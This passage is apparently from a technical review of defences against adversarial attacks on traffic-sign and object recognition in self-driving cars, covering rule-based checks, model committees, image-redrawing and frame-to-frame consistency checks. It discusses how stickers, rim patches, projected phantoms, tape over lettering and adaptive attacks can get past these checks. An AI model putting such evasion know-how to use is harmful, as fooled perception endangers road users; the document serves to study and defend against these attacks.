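KEMLP corrects the label instead of raising an alarm, but it is easy to turn into a consistency check that raises an alarm whenever KEMLP's output differs from the classifier's.

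### Where the weights come from

KEMLP learns its weights from labelled examples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the correct answers most probable. Two rates determine how much an attribute model counts. For the model that looks for the word STOP, the truth rate α is the share of stop signs on which it finds the word, and the false rate ε is the share of other signs on which it does. Gürel and colleagues prove that the best weight is at least

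ln( α(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − α)) )

with α at its lowest and ε at its highest across normal and attacked images. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this is ln 16, or about 2.8. A model that works well on clean images but fails under attack therefore gets a lower guaranteed weight.

The weights also depend on how common attacks are. A classifier might label every normal image correctly but only 5% of attacked ones. If half of all images are attacked, it is right 52.5% of the time. Its accuracy alone would give it a weight of ln(0.525/0.475), or 0.1, so the attribute models would almost entirely determine the result. If one image in a thousand is attacked, its weight rises to 7.0, enough to outweigh two attribute models with weights of 2.8 each.

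Attacks on real roads are surely rarer than one in a thousand, so with weights fitted to real traffic, the classifier would always override the attribute models and the check would have no effect. Gürel and colleagues address this with a parameter, β, that sets the assumed balance of normal and attacked images. For the check to protect against attacks, a designer has to assume they are far more common than they are, and accept that the attribute models will sometimes override a correct classifier.

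### What the robustness theorem requires

Gürel and colleagues also prove conditions under which KEMLP is more accurate than the classifier alone, averaged over normal and attacked images. The proof assumes that, for a given true label, the models make mistakes independently of one another on both normal and attacked images.

The simplest case has n sufficient and n necessary attribute models, all with the same α and ε, and a classifier that is always right on normal images and always wrong on attacked ones. If the two kinds of sign are equally common, then

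accuracy ≥ 1 − exp( −2n(α − ε)² )

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, two models of each kind guarantee an accuracy of 76%, and five of each guarantee 97%. With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4, five of each guarantee only 33%. Using more of these weaker models can make up for their lower quality, but it takes about 50 of each kind to guarantee 98%.

For the general case, let A be the classifier's average accuracy and A_D its accuracy on images of type D, either normal or attacked. KEMLP is certain to do better than the classifier if, for both types of image,

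γ > √( (4/(n + 1)) × ln(1/(1 − A)) )

where γ = (A_D − ½ + Σα − Σε)/(n + 1). The first sum runs over one kind of attribute model and the second over the other, whichever way round makes γ smaller.

This condition is hard to meet. For a classifier that correctly labels 100% of normal images and 5% of attacked ones, in equal numbers, and attribute models with α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 even under attack, the condition requires at least seven models of each kind, but a road sign doesn't have fourteen separate attributes. The paper's appendix has a tighter version, and KEMLP can beat the classifier without meeting the condition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee much for a realistic set of rules.

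It is also doubtful that the attribute models fail independently, because darkness, distance and motion blur make a stop sign's octagon and lettering hard to read at once, and one large sticker can obscure both. The theorem is best read as an argument for choosing attribute models that fail for different reasons.

### Results by type of attack

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 types of German sign, using 3,888 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. For the sticker attack, they replaced the German stop signs with American ones. The attribute models covered colour, shape and content. The table shows the percentage of signs that an ordinary classifier classified correctly, alone and inside KEMLP.

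| Condition | Classifier alone | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Stickers on stop signs (RP2) | 5.0 | 87.5 |
| Digital change of up to 8 levels in 255 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| Digital change of up to 32 levels in 255 | 3.6 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial snow, strong | 24.5 | 53.2 |
| Adversarial JPEG distortion, strong | 27.0 | 63.4 |
| Adversarial stretching, strong | 24.3 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary fog | 76.2 | 78.1 |
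| Ordinary change of contrast | 57.6 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary change of brightness | 85.5 | 89.6 |

The sticker result is the most relevant to driving but probably rests on the fewest images. Every percentage in that experiment is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test images. Training also worked against stickers without the rules. A classifier trained on images with small adversarial rectangles got 90% of the stickered signs right alone and 100% with KEMLP. The main strength of the rules is that they help against attacks the classifier was not trained for. Against digital changes of up to 8 levels, KEMLP raised the same classifier's score from 29% to 68%.

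The table somewhat overstates KEMLP's performance because β varied with the type of change (0.4 for stickers, 0.8 for digital and other adversarial changes, and 0.2 for ordinary fog, contrast and brightness), while a car would have to use one value for everything. In a separate comparison with β fixed at 0.5, KEMLP still did better than the classifiers alone across 46 attacks.

A more serious limitation is that the attackers with full knowledge targeted only the main classifier, not the attribute models. Gürel and colleagues also tested attacks developed on a copy of the whole pipeline, but these are weaker than attacking the pipeline directly. The 87.5% is therefore an upper limit against an attacker who knows the rules.

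KEMLP lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.1 percentage points, so it replaced a correct classification with a wrong one on at least 1.1% of them, which is a lot for a camera that delivers 20 frames a second.

### Learning the rule from examples

People have to write KEMLP's rules, but *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2023) uses inductive logic programming (ILP) to learn such rules automatically. An ILP system takes background facts B and examples E and looks for a rule H such that B and H together imply E.

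The first step turns each image into facts. Software removes the background and smooths out noise. OpenCV, a standard library for image processing, then picks out areas of each colour, traces their contours and fits polygons to find the shape. EasyOCR, a text recognition program, reads any words and numbers. A word counts as a close match for "stop" if it shares at least three letters with it. A stop sign called p1 and a 30 km/h sign called n1 become:

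- p1: red, white, octagon, has a word, the word closely matches "stop"
- n1: red, white, circle, has a number, the number is 30

The team gave these facts to two ILP systems. Aleph, the older one, starts from a positive example, collects everything that is true of it and searches for a shorter rule that covers many positive examples and few negative ones. Metagol fills in templates, such as one in which P(x, y) holds if Q(x, z) and R(z, y) hold for some z.

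Metagol and Aleph both learned the rule that a sign is a stop sign if it has a word that closely matches "stop". Metagol needed one stop sign and one other sign to learn it. Aleph needed eight of each, and its accuracy with two of each was about 65%. These figures are averages over 100 random choices of training examples.

The rule then classified every test image correctly, including stop signs with three kinds of RP2 sticker and others altered by AdvCam, an attack that disguises its pattern as stains. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 images of German signs correctly classified 0%, 0% and 6.6% of the images in the three RP2 sets and 66.6% of the AdvCam images.

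The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. A result of 6.6% suggests one correct answer out of 15. If that test set had 15 images, a perfect score on it is compatible with a true error rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence. The training images came from Wikimedia Commons, not from a moving car. The attackers designed both patterns to fool neural classifiers, and nobody in this experiment tried to fool EasyOCR, which also contains neural networks.

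### A rule that reads only one word

The learned rule leaves out the octagon and the colour because ILP systems are biased towards short rules, and the word alone separates all the examples. Adding the shape would not improve the rule's fit to those examples, though the shape would matter a great deal on the road.

If dirt, snow or a sticker hides two of the four letters, the rule no longer finds a stop sign. The octagon and the red paint are still visible, and the software may even have recorded both as facts, but the rule doesn't use them. An attacker therefore needs only a plain piece of tape, which might well not fool a neural classifier. The rule also fails if the lettering is faded or too far away to read.

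The rule also fails on stop signs abroad. The words ARRÊT in Quebec, ALTO in Mexico, PARE in Brazil and DUR in Turkey each share fewer than three letters with STOP. SHOP and STEP do share three letters with it, so a misread or irrelevant word could make another sign pass as a stop sign.

Language is the easier problem to fix because the rule is readable. Chaghazardi and colleagues point out that a new fact can go into the background knowledge without retraining. Their example is a new animal symbol for a warning sign, but a line stating that ARRÊT matches "stop" would work the same way.

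Because a sign's text can be missing, a checker needs a second attribute, such as shape, and the designer has to choose whether to require both or accept either. Suppose the text and shape models each find their attribute on 90% of real stop signs and on 1% of other objects, independently. Requiring both accepts 81% of real signs and 0.01% of other objects, while accepting either raises those rates to 99% and about 2%. The stricter rule would help a car that stores a sign after one detection, since it accepts fewer false signs, but it would miss a stop sign with tape over its lettering in every frame up to the junction.

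Checking the text is still worthwhile because people depend on it to recognise a stop sign. Ma and colleagues generated attack images from descriptions of a stop sign, leaving out one feature at a time, and asked 100 people what they saw. Without the text, only 19% of answers were "stop sign". The recognition models apparently didn't depend on the text and relied more on shape and colour. A poster that fools a model without fooling drivers is therefore likely to lack a readable STOP, and a rule that requires the word should reject it.

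### Signs that share everything but a number

The stop sign is the easiest sign to check because its shape and word are unique to it. German speed limit signs are all round and white with a red border, and differ only in the number.

*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) introduced a classifier that describes each German sign by its colour, shape, symbol and text, then derives the class from logical rules over these four attributes. One rule, for example, specifies a red triangle with the road-narrows symbol. A follow-up, *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), counts the attributes in which two classes differ. In the full set of German signs, some classes differ in only one attribute, so the robustness radius, the number of wrong attributes that the classifier is guaranteed to tolerate, is zero.

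Error-correcting codes follow the same arithmetic. A system can detect one wrong attribute if every pair of signs differs in at least two attributes, but to correct it, every pair must differ in at least three. A stop sign and a speed limit sign differ in shape and text, so if an attack changes only the text, the result is an octagon with the text 30. No such sign exists, so the check can raise an alarm. If an attack changes a 30 to an 80, the result is a valid speed limit sign, and no rule about attributes can detect the change, however reliable the other attribute models are.

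The follow-up merged similar classes to get a radius above zero. One merged class contains eight speed limits, from 20 to 120 km/h. The guarantee therefore covers confusion between a speed limit and a priority-road sign, but not between limits of 20 and 120, which a car needs to tell apart. Only a second, independent reading of the digits, or evidence from outside the sign such as a map, can protect the number itself.

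### When the attribute models are wrong

A rule is only as reliable as the model that detects the attribute. A neural network trained on pictures of octagons may not measure the outline at all. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) notes that in realistic images only one class of sign is octagonal, and that class also carries the word STOP. A network that learns "octagon" from such images may have learned to detect the word instead. KEMLP would then count the word as two pieces of evidence, and one sticker could remove both. To separate the attributes, the paper uses 7,227 generated images of signs with mixed features, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign and a yellow, triangular 100 km/h sign.

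The night-time sign classifier in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) has a similar weakness as a defence. Its module for shape and colour, which the paper calls the two most discriminative attributes, derives both from the same numerical summary of the image that the rest of the classifier uses. A pattern that distorts this summary can distort the label, shape and colour together. This may not matter for poor light, which the classifier is meant to handle, but it makes the attributes a weak check against attacks.

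The best evidence on learned shape detectors comes from *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for sticker attacks. It uses software to add adversarial patches to 14,651 signs in real street photographs, matching each sign's angle and lighting. In one version of the test, detectors only had to assign each sign to one of 11 groups defined by shape and size, such as octagon, circle or large diamond. Two patches of 10 by 20 inches made three undefended detectors miss the sign or give the wrong group in 82% to 86% of cases. Stickers don't change a sign's shape, so detectors that relied on its outline should have coped better. Adversarial training cut the failure rate to 4% for one detector but only to 54% and 64% for the other two.

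Smaller patches caused far fewer misses. In the main test, with 100 types of sign, undefended detectors missed 4% to 19% of signs without a patch, 15% to 34% with a 10-by-10-inch patch, and 50% to 73% with the two large patches. On a 36-inch stop sign, the two large patches cover about 37% of the face, so most of the sign is still visible. Covering the whole face would destroy the text and colour and leave only the outline. A measured octagon would then be the only remaining evidence of a stop sign, and a rule that treats it as sufficient could still make the car stop.

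A sign's outline can be measured without training a network on shapes. Hingun and colleagues did this to check their own labels, using what amounts to a consistency check. They traced the contour of each sign's segmentation mask, the set of pixels that belong to the sign, and stretched a convex hull around it like a rubber band. They fitted an ellipse, and if the fit was poor, a polygon. If the resulting shape disagreed with a neural network's label, a person looked at the sign. The hull repairs a dent in the middle of an edge but can't restore a hidden corner.

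The difficulty is that a car would have to produce its own masks, which the benchmark supplied with its photographs. It would usually do this with a segmentation network, which an attacker can also target. Tracing the sign's contour by colour, as in the ILP experiment, avoids the network but depends on the light and on the background being a different colour from the sign.

Attackers may also target a sign's edge. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, designed patches that follow the rim of a sign and blend in with it, leaving the number or symbol uncovered so that drivers are less likely to notice the patches. They report success rates of up to 90% against sign classifiers and say printed patches kept working at different distances and angles.

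These results concern classifiers, and a patch along the rim might or might not defeat a shape check. It covers the edge that a contour tracer follows, so it could make a clean octagon look ragged. But if the patch closely matches the sign's colours, it may pass for part of the sign and leave the contour intact. Ji and colleagues leave the middle of the sign unaltered, so a text reader should still find STOP or 30. Stickers on the lettering disrupt the text but leave the outline intact. An attacker who wants to defeat both shape and text checks has to alter the rim and the middle, which makes the attack harder to hide from people.

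### Changing the signs

The rules are weak where signs are too alike. *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design* (Shua, David and Sharif, 2024) proposes redesigning signs so that networks are less likely to confuse them. The redesign keeps the outer shapes, because drivers know that a triangle means a warning, and changes the symbols inside and their colours.

For each of seven German signs, a program tried five alternative symbols found on the internet, trained a network on each and kept the symbol whose network best withstood attacks. It then adjusted the colours step by step while training the network. The baselines were networks that already had adversarial training. The share of signs classified correctly rose from 68% to 84% against simulated stickers over about 5% of the image, and from 49% to 74% against small digital changes. On normal images, it rose from 96% to 97% and from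 88% to 93% respectively.

Colour helped more than the new symbols did. This makes sense because if every warning sign has a symbol in its own colour, two warning signs differ in two attributes instead of one, and a check can detect when the symbol and colour don't match. But the choice of colours mattered, since random colours, or seven colours as far apart as possible, did worse than changing the symbols alone.

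People identified the new signs almost as accurately as the standard ones. In a study with 108 participants, those who saw the standard signs identified 94% correctly, compared with 93% for the design made to resist stickers and 90% for the one made to resist digital changes. All participants saw a legend first, so the study doesn't show how a driver would react to an unfamiliar sign at speed.

Shua and colleagues say that the method isn't ready for use on roads. They tested seven signs out of at least 43, simulated the attacks on a computer and did not design for colour-blind drivers. The seven did not include speed limit signs, which would benefit most. Paint also fades, and any country that adopted new designs would have both old and new signs for years, so a check would have to accept both during that time.

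## Comparing the answers of independent models

A second neural network can check things that rules about road signs can't, such as the number on a speed limit sign or the presence of a pedestrian. If two networks give different answers for the same image, at least one is wrong, so the system can raise an alarm. This comparison misses an attack if both networks make the same mistake.

### Why an attack on one model may not work on another

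An attacker with a copy of a model can work out, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In a second model with different weights, many of the same changes push away from the wrong answer and cancel out others that push towards it.

A toy example gives an idea of the effect. Suppose two models each add up the n colour values of an image, with a weight of +1 or −1 on each value. The attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction that lowers the first model's score, which falls by εn. If a share s of the second model's weights have the same sign as the first model's, the second score falls by

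εn(2s − 1)

An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If the two sets of weights are unrelated, s is close to one half and the second score typically moves by about ε√n. For this image that is 55ε, or about 2% of the shift in the first score. If 75% of the weights have the same sign in both models, the second score falls half as far as the first. Real networks are far more complicated, but attacks tend to transfer between models that have learned similar features.

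Ma and colleagues simulated false stop signs against eight detectors and found both very low and very high transfer between models. SIB, a 2019 attack that adjusts individual pixels, succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was built for, but in under 5% on most of the others. A second detector would have exposed nearly all of these signs. The team's own posters again transferred well, succeeding in 83% of cases on average and in all cases on Mask R-CNN. The researchers don't know why, but one likely reason is that the posters contain the shapes and colours of a stop sign, which every detector has to learn.

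*PHANTOM* (2025) reports similar results for anamorphic images, which look right only from a particular viewpoint. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked on four detectors with different architectures and was most effective at 6 to 8 m from the car. An image that resembles a real object from the car's position is likely to fool any model trained to find that object.

### Independent mistakes and false alarms

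Suppose an attack fools one model in 80% of attempts. If it also fools a second model in 10% of attempts, and the two models fail independently, it fools both in 8%. If the second model fails in 70% of the cases in which the first does, the attack fools both in 56%.

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. If an attack fools each of five models 20% of the time, it fools a majority of them 6% of the time when their failures are independent, but 20% of the time when they always fail together. The accuracy guarantee for attribute models joined by logical rules also depends on independent failures.

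Independence is a disadvantage on ordinary images. If two models each miss 2% of real signs independently, they disagree on about 4% of signs, and each disagreement is a false alarm, whereas models that always miss the same signs never disagree. The designer therefore needs two models that agree on ordinary images but disagree under attack, and these aims conflict.

### Comparing boxes with outlines

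*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) tests many pairs of models to see which work best. In each pair, one model does object detection and the other does instance segmentation, which also finds and labels objects but marks each object's exact pixels.

The check puts a box around each segmented object and compares it with the detector's boxes. Two detections match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area inside both boxes divided by the area inside at least one, and it must exceed a threshold such as 50%. If the detector reports N_det objects, the segmentation model reports N_seg, and M of them match, then

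C_det = M/N_det

C_seg = M/N_seg

and the consistency score C is the harmonic mean of the two:

C = 2 × C_det × C_seg / (C_det + C_seg) = 2M/(N_det + N_seg)

If the detector finds ten objects in a street and the segmentation model finds eight, with seven matching, the score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects, of which only two match, the score falls to 4/48, or 0.08. The check raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold. For a Faster R-CNN detector, the researchers note that a threshold of 0.75 would flag some clean images, while 0.2 would miss some attacks.

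The experiment paired each of six detectors with each of five segmentation models, giving 30 pairs, and used 1,000 images from BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. For each of the 11 models, the researchers made an attacked copy of every image by changing each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then ran all the models on all the copies.

The table shows how some of the models scored when the attack targeted Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image). The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well the detections match the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

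| Model | Task | Backbone | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the target) | Detection | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| RetinaNet | Detection | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet-101 | 20.5 | 4.2 |
| Mask2Former | Segmentation | Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 |

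How well the attack transferred depended more on a model's backbone than on its task. The attack on the detector almost disabled a segmentation model with the same backbone, while a version of the detector with a Swin-T backbone kept more than half its accuracy. A second model with a different task is therefore not independent if it extracts the same features.

These results suggest pairing models with different backbones, but the pairs that detected attacks best combined similar models. In the best pairs, which reached a ROC-AUC of 0.999, both models had an R-CNN design and a ResNet backbone. All 30 pairs had a ROC-AUC above 0.85, whichever of the two models the attack targeted, and most were above 0.95.

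Chen and colleagues explain that the attack damages two similar models in different ways. Under attack, for example, Faster R-CNN reported many more false riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN, which left few matching detections. Similar models also agree more on clean images. Even without an attack, Mask2Former reported many objects that weren't there, which made its disagreements less informative.

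The result depends on the kind of attack, though. This attack changes the whole image to cause as many errors as possible, and two models are unlikely to falsely detect the same crowd of motorcycles. Someone who puts up a false stop sign wants one specific error. If both models detect a stop sign in the same place, the detections match and the score rises slightly. Ma and colleagues' posters fooled many detectors in this way, so the advice to use similar models probably doesn't hold for appearing attacks.

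Chen and colleagues also compared their check with RobustDet, a method that modifies a detector to make it harder to fool. They report detection rates of 99.9% for the check and 19% for RobustDet. This comparison isn't very informative, because RobustDet doesn't raise alarms. Its 19% is the share of attacked images on which its output still matched the correct answers well enough. The speed figures are more useful. The check ran at 20 frames a second with two models totalling 350 MB, and RobustDet ran at 11 frames a second with 643 MB.

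### Attacking both models at once

The tests described so far attacked one model at a time. Chen and colleagues also tested a joint attack, meant to fool both models, and an adaptive attack, meant to fool both models and make their outputs match.

| Attack | Detection accuracy | Segmentation accuracy | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
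| Segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The joint attack disabled both models, but their errors differed enough for the check to separate attacked images from clean ones easily. The adaptive attack raised the score to 0.52, halfway between the scores for attacks on one model and those for clean images, and lost little of its effect on accuracy. When the researchers weighted the attack almost entirely toward making the outputs match, the check's ROC-AUC fell to 0.95. SCEME, the context check, did far worse against adaptive attacks.

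There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.95. First, the accuracy figures in the table match those of RetinaNet with a PVT backbone and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50, which have different backbones. Second, the researchers recommend pairs that share a backbone type, which could make it easier to push both models towards the same error.

The adaptive attack was also harder than an attack on the road would need to be, because it was designed to ruin the output for the whole image while making the two models' errors agree. If an attacker made one sign disappear from both models' outputs, every other object in the scene would still be correctly matched, so the score would barely change.

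### One stop sign on a test drive

Chen and colleagues also tried their check on a vehicle. They used ShapeShifter, a published attack, to optimize a pattern to make the object detector miss a stop sign, and printed a sign with that pattern. They then drove towards it from 50 m away, using a front camera and running both models and the check on a mid-range processor.

The detector missed the sign at 25 m and at 20 m. Instance segmentation still found it at both distances, and the check detected the attack. The check only logged the alert, so the test doesn't show how the car would have responded. At 30 mph, a car needs about 15 m to stop, so it would have 10 m, or three quarters of a second, to start braking after an alarm at 25 m, and less than 0.4 seconds after an alarm at 20 m.

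This is useful evidence because the second model supplied the box that a hiding attack removes. But the test used only one sign, and the attack targeted only the detector. A pattern designed to attack both models would be a much harder test.

The consistency score may also work less well in traffic. If the stop sign is the only object in view and the detector misses it, the score is 0. If there are nine other objects and both models find them all, the score is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the average of 0.91 for clean images in the table above. Because the score covers the whole scene, one missing object hardly affects it when there are many others, although Chen and colleagues say the check works wherever the perturbation is in the image.

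A designer could avoid this by raising an alarm whenever only one model finds a stop sign. But this would also cause false alarms when one model misses a sign without an attack, which would happen often with distant signs.

### A committee for projected signs

Two detectors are unlikely to give different answers for a realistic picture of a stop sign, since both rely on the features that the picture reproduces. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) calls a flat image of an object a "phantom" when someone projects or displays it to deceive a driver-assistance system. In one of the paper's tests, a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of a road because a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds (two or three frames at 20 frames a second) in an advertisement on a digital billboard.

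They also projected a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X, which braked from 18 to 14 mph. The car had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and neither could have detected a solid object there. The team suspects that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and reacts to an object even if only the camera detects it. Tesla has changed its hardware and software since 2020, so its current cars may behave differently.

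Nassi and colleagues built a check called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. When the car's detector finds a sign, the check cuts out that part of the image and passes a different version of it to each of four small neural networks:

- The context model gets the area around the sign, with the sign itself removed, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface model gets the sign in full colour and looks for signs of bricks, leaves or other textures showing through.
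- The light model gets only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign gives off more light than a painted one.
- The depth model gets the optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next.

Optical flow reveals depth because nearby objects move across the image faster than distant ones as the car drives. In the image, a sign on a post moves differently from the building behind it, while a sign projected onto the building moves with it.

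A fifth network, the combiner, decides whether the sign is real. Its input is the four models' internal activations, which contain more detail than their yes-or-no answers.

Most committees give every network the same image and rely on the networks making different mistakes. GhostBusters gives each network different evidence, which is a better reason to expect independent mistakes. The context model can't react to a pattern on the sign because it never receives those pixels. The surface and light models are less independent because both use the sign's pixels.

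### What each member adds

The team collected images of real signs by filming city streets at night from a moving car, and images of phantoms by driving past signs projected onto nine surfaces. These recordings gave 20,432 training images and 5,108 test images. They trained the context model on a separate set of 20,658 street images with the centre blanked out, only some of which had originally had a sign there.

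GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms in the test set with no false alarms. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, so it missed four times as many. The seven sign detectors in the study accepted between 81% and 99.7% of phantoms on their own, but under 1% on average with GhostBusters. Checking a sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

Removing any one member made the committee perform worse, but sometimes only slightly. Nassi and colleagues mention a version without the depth model that reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99, compared with just over 0.99 for the full committee. That version needs only one frame, which could justify the slightly lower score when a false sign appears for an eighth of a second.

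The four members gave different answers for 90% of the images, so a check that raised an alarm at every disagreement would be useless. GhostBusters depends on its combiner to learn which disagreements matter. The combiner learned from projected phantoms, so it may do less well on other kinds.

The false-alarm rate of zero also needs careful interpretation, because the team chose the threshold to produce it. If half the test images, or 2,554, showed real signs, finding no false alarms among them would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.1%. The test may also have been easier because neighbouring frames in the recordings look alike. If the team split the frames at random, most test images had near-copies in the training set, on the same nine surfaces.

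The researchers also tried eight attacks by someone with full knowledge of the models. On average, the committee was more than 50 percentage points more accurate than any one member under attack. They argue that a projector gives an attacker little control over some of the evidence. For example, projecting onto a smooth wall avoids a strange texture, but signs don't usually hang on walls. Headlights wash out a projection, and no pattern can give it depth. The experiment compares each attacked member alone with the committee that includes it, so it is weaker evidence about an attack optimized against all four members and the combiner together.

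*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes false road signs hidden in printed advertisements, and reports that commercial driver-assistance systems ignored a sign's colour and surroundings. The surface and light models would detect little wrong with a printed sign, because paper is smooth and reflects light much as a real sign does. The context model could still reject a stop sign on the side of a bus, but a print fixed to a post at a junction would have the right surroundings and depth.

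A patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), uses the same design of several networks and a combiner, and covers traffic objects in general. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *PhaDe*, proposed another detector for phantom attacks on autonomous vehicles.

### Redrawing the image from its label

*What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents ContraNet, which checks a classifier's label using a second network that generates images. If the classifier labels a sign as a speed limit, ContraNet redraws the image as a speed limit sign and compares the result with the original.

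The generator g takes the image x and the predicted label y and produces a new image:

x′ = g(x, y)

The team trained the generator on clean images with their correct labels, so it learned to produce images that fit both. When the label is right, x′ looks much like x. When stickers cause the classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the generator adds features of a speed limit sign, and x′ no longer resembles x. SCEME's auto-encoders work on a similar principle, but they rebuild a context profile instead of an image.

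*MixDefense* (2021), which describes an earlier version of ContraNet, trains another network to measure how similar two images are in meaning. The defense raises an alarm when the distance between x and x′ is too large. Comparing them pixel by pixel would not work well, because even a good redrawing differs from the original in many small ways.

This approach is strongest when the attacker has changed the image very little, because the original object is still clearly visible and contradicts the false label. To pass the check, the attacker has to make the image look more like the false label. Yang and colleagues report that the images that got past ContraNet in their adaptive tests had come to resemble the target class, and so were less deceptive to a person. A stop sign repainted to look like a speed limit sign would mislead drivers as well.

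A false sign can look much more like its label than a stickered sign does. In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested ContraNet on stop signs they had generated. It detected those without text and missed those with text, but Ma and colleagues report neither the detection rates nor how many real signs it rejected. The number of real signs rejected matters because NutNet, another defence in the same test that also uses a generative model, let only 4% of real signs through to the sign recognition system while cutting the attack's success rate to 44%.

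Ma and colleagues conclude that ContraNet relies more on text than on shape or texture, and they consider this promising. People also rely on text, so an attacker who must add readable text to pass the check produces something close to an ordinary counterfeit sign, which drivers and road authorities can recognise.

Ma and colleagues note that people might not recognise the lettering in some of the images that ContraNet missed, so an attacker may not need readable text, only marks that look like letters to a network. A text reader that has to find the actual word STOP would be a stricter test, and it could run alongside ContraNet.

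ContraNet could in principle help with the hardest case for rules about signs, an attack that makes a model read a 30 speed limit sign as an 80. The generator would draw an 80, while the original image would still show a 30. But the signs differ by only one digit, so the distance between the images would be small, especially when the sign is far away and fills few pixels. ContraNet cannot check a sign that an attack hides from the model, because it needs a label to redraw the sign.

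## Comparing a frame with one predicted from earlier frames

ContraNet has to generate the image it uses for comparison. A moving car already has a similar image in its previous camera frame, which shows almost the same scene from almost the same place a twentieth of a second earlier. If a model gives very different outputs for the two frames, at least one output is probably wrong.

### Labels that change for a single frame

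The simplest check of this kind compares only the labels. Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, built one for networks that classify video clips of human actions. They run the classifier on each frame separately and call a frame an exception if its label differs from the labels of both its neighbours. For a clip of T frames, where f(n) is the label of frame n, the exception index is

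α = (1/T) × (number of frames where f(n) ≠ f(n − 1) and f(n) ≠ f(n + 1))

A clip whose index is below the lower of two thresholds counts as clean. One between the thresholds counts as a sparse attack, which alters only a few frames, and one above the higher threshold counts as a dense attack, which alters every frame. In a sample of 200 clean and 200 attacked clips, simple thresholds were enough to tell the groups apart.

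This index would miss many errors on the road. If a classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign in one of 20 frames, the index is 0.05. If it makes the same mistake in two frames in a row, each has a neighbour with the same label, so neither counts as an exception and the index is 0. The index is also 0 if the classifier misreads the sign this way in all 20 frames.

### How AdvIT makes a pseudo-frame

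*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents a check that allows for movement between frames, so it can compare the positions of objects as well as their labels. It uses optical flow, which GhostBusters used to judge depth. Optical flow describes how far each pixel has moved sideways (Δu) and up or down (Δv) since an earlier frame. Classical methods look for movements that match each pixel to one of similar brightness and keep neighbouring pixels moving together. Newer methods use a trained neural network to estimate the movement, such as the FlowNet model in AdvIT.

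For each new frame, AdvIT does the following:

1. It estimates the optical flow from an earlier frame to the current one.
2. It adds a little random noise to the flow and moves the earlier frame's pixels accordingly, which is called warping. The result is a pseudo-frame, with the pixels of the earlier frame in the positions of the current one.
3. It runs the same model on the pseudo-frame and the current frame.
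4. It measures how well the two outputs agree, and can repeat the process with several earlier frames.
5. It raises an alarm if the agreement is too low.

Suppose the centre of a stop sign was at pixel (150, 80) in the earlier frame and is now at (155, 78). The flow there is (5, −2), so AdvIT moves the sign five pixels right and two up. If someone has tampered with the current frame to hide the sign, the pseudo-frame still shows it in unaltered pixels. The detector finds a sign in the pseudo-frame but none in the current frame, so AdvIT raises an alarm.

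Lo (2021) points out in *Adversarial Attacks & Defenses in Video* that AdvIT needs no training. Unlike SCEME, it can therefore work with a new detector immediately, although someone still has to choose the threshold.

### Measuring agreement between boxes

How AdvIT measures agreement depends on the model's task. For a model that labels every pixel, it uses the share of pixels with the same label in both frames. For a model that estimates people's poses, it uses the mean squared distance between the two sets of body positions. For object detection, it uses intersection over union (IoU), the measure of overlap in Chen and colleagues' check.

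Suppose the detector draws a 40-by-40-pixel box around the sign in both frames, but one box is 4 pixels further to the right. The overlap is 36 × 40 = 1,440 pixels, and the IoU is 1,440 / (1,600 + 1,600 − 1,440), or about 0.82.

AdvIT matches each box in the pseudo-frame with the box in the current frame that overlaps it most, then averages the IoUs of these pairs. If the scene contains a sign with an IoU of 0.82 and a car with an IoU of 0.90, the score is 0.86. If an attack hides the sign in the current frame, the sign's IoU falls to 0 and the score falls to 0.45.

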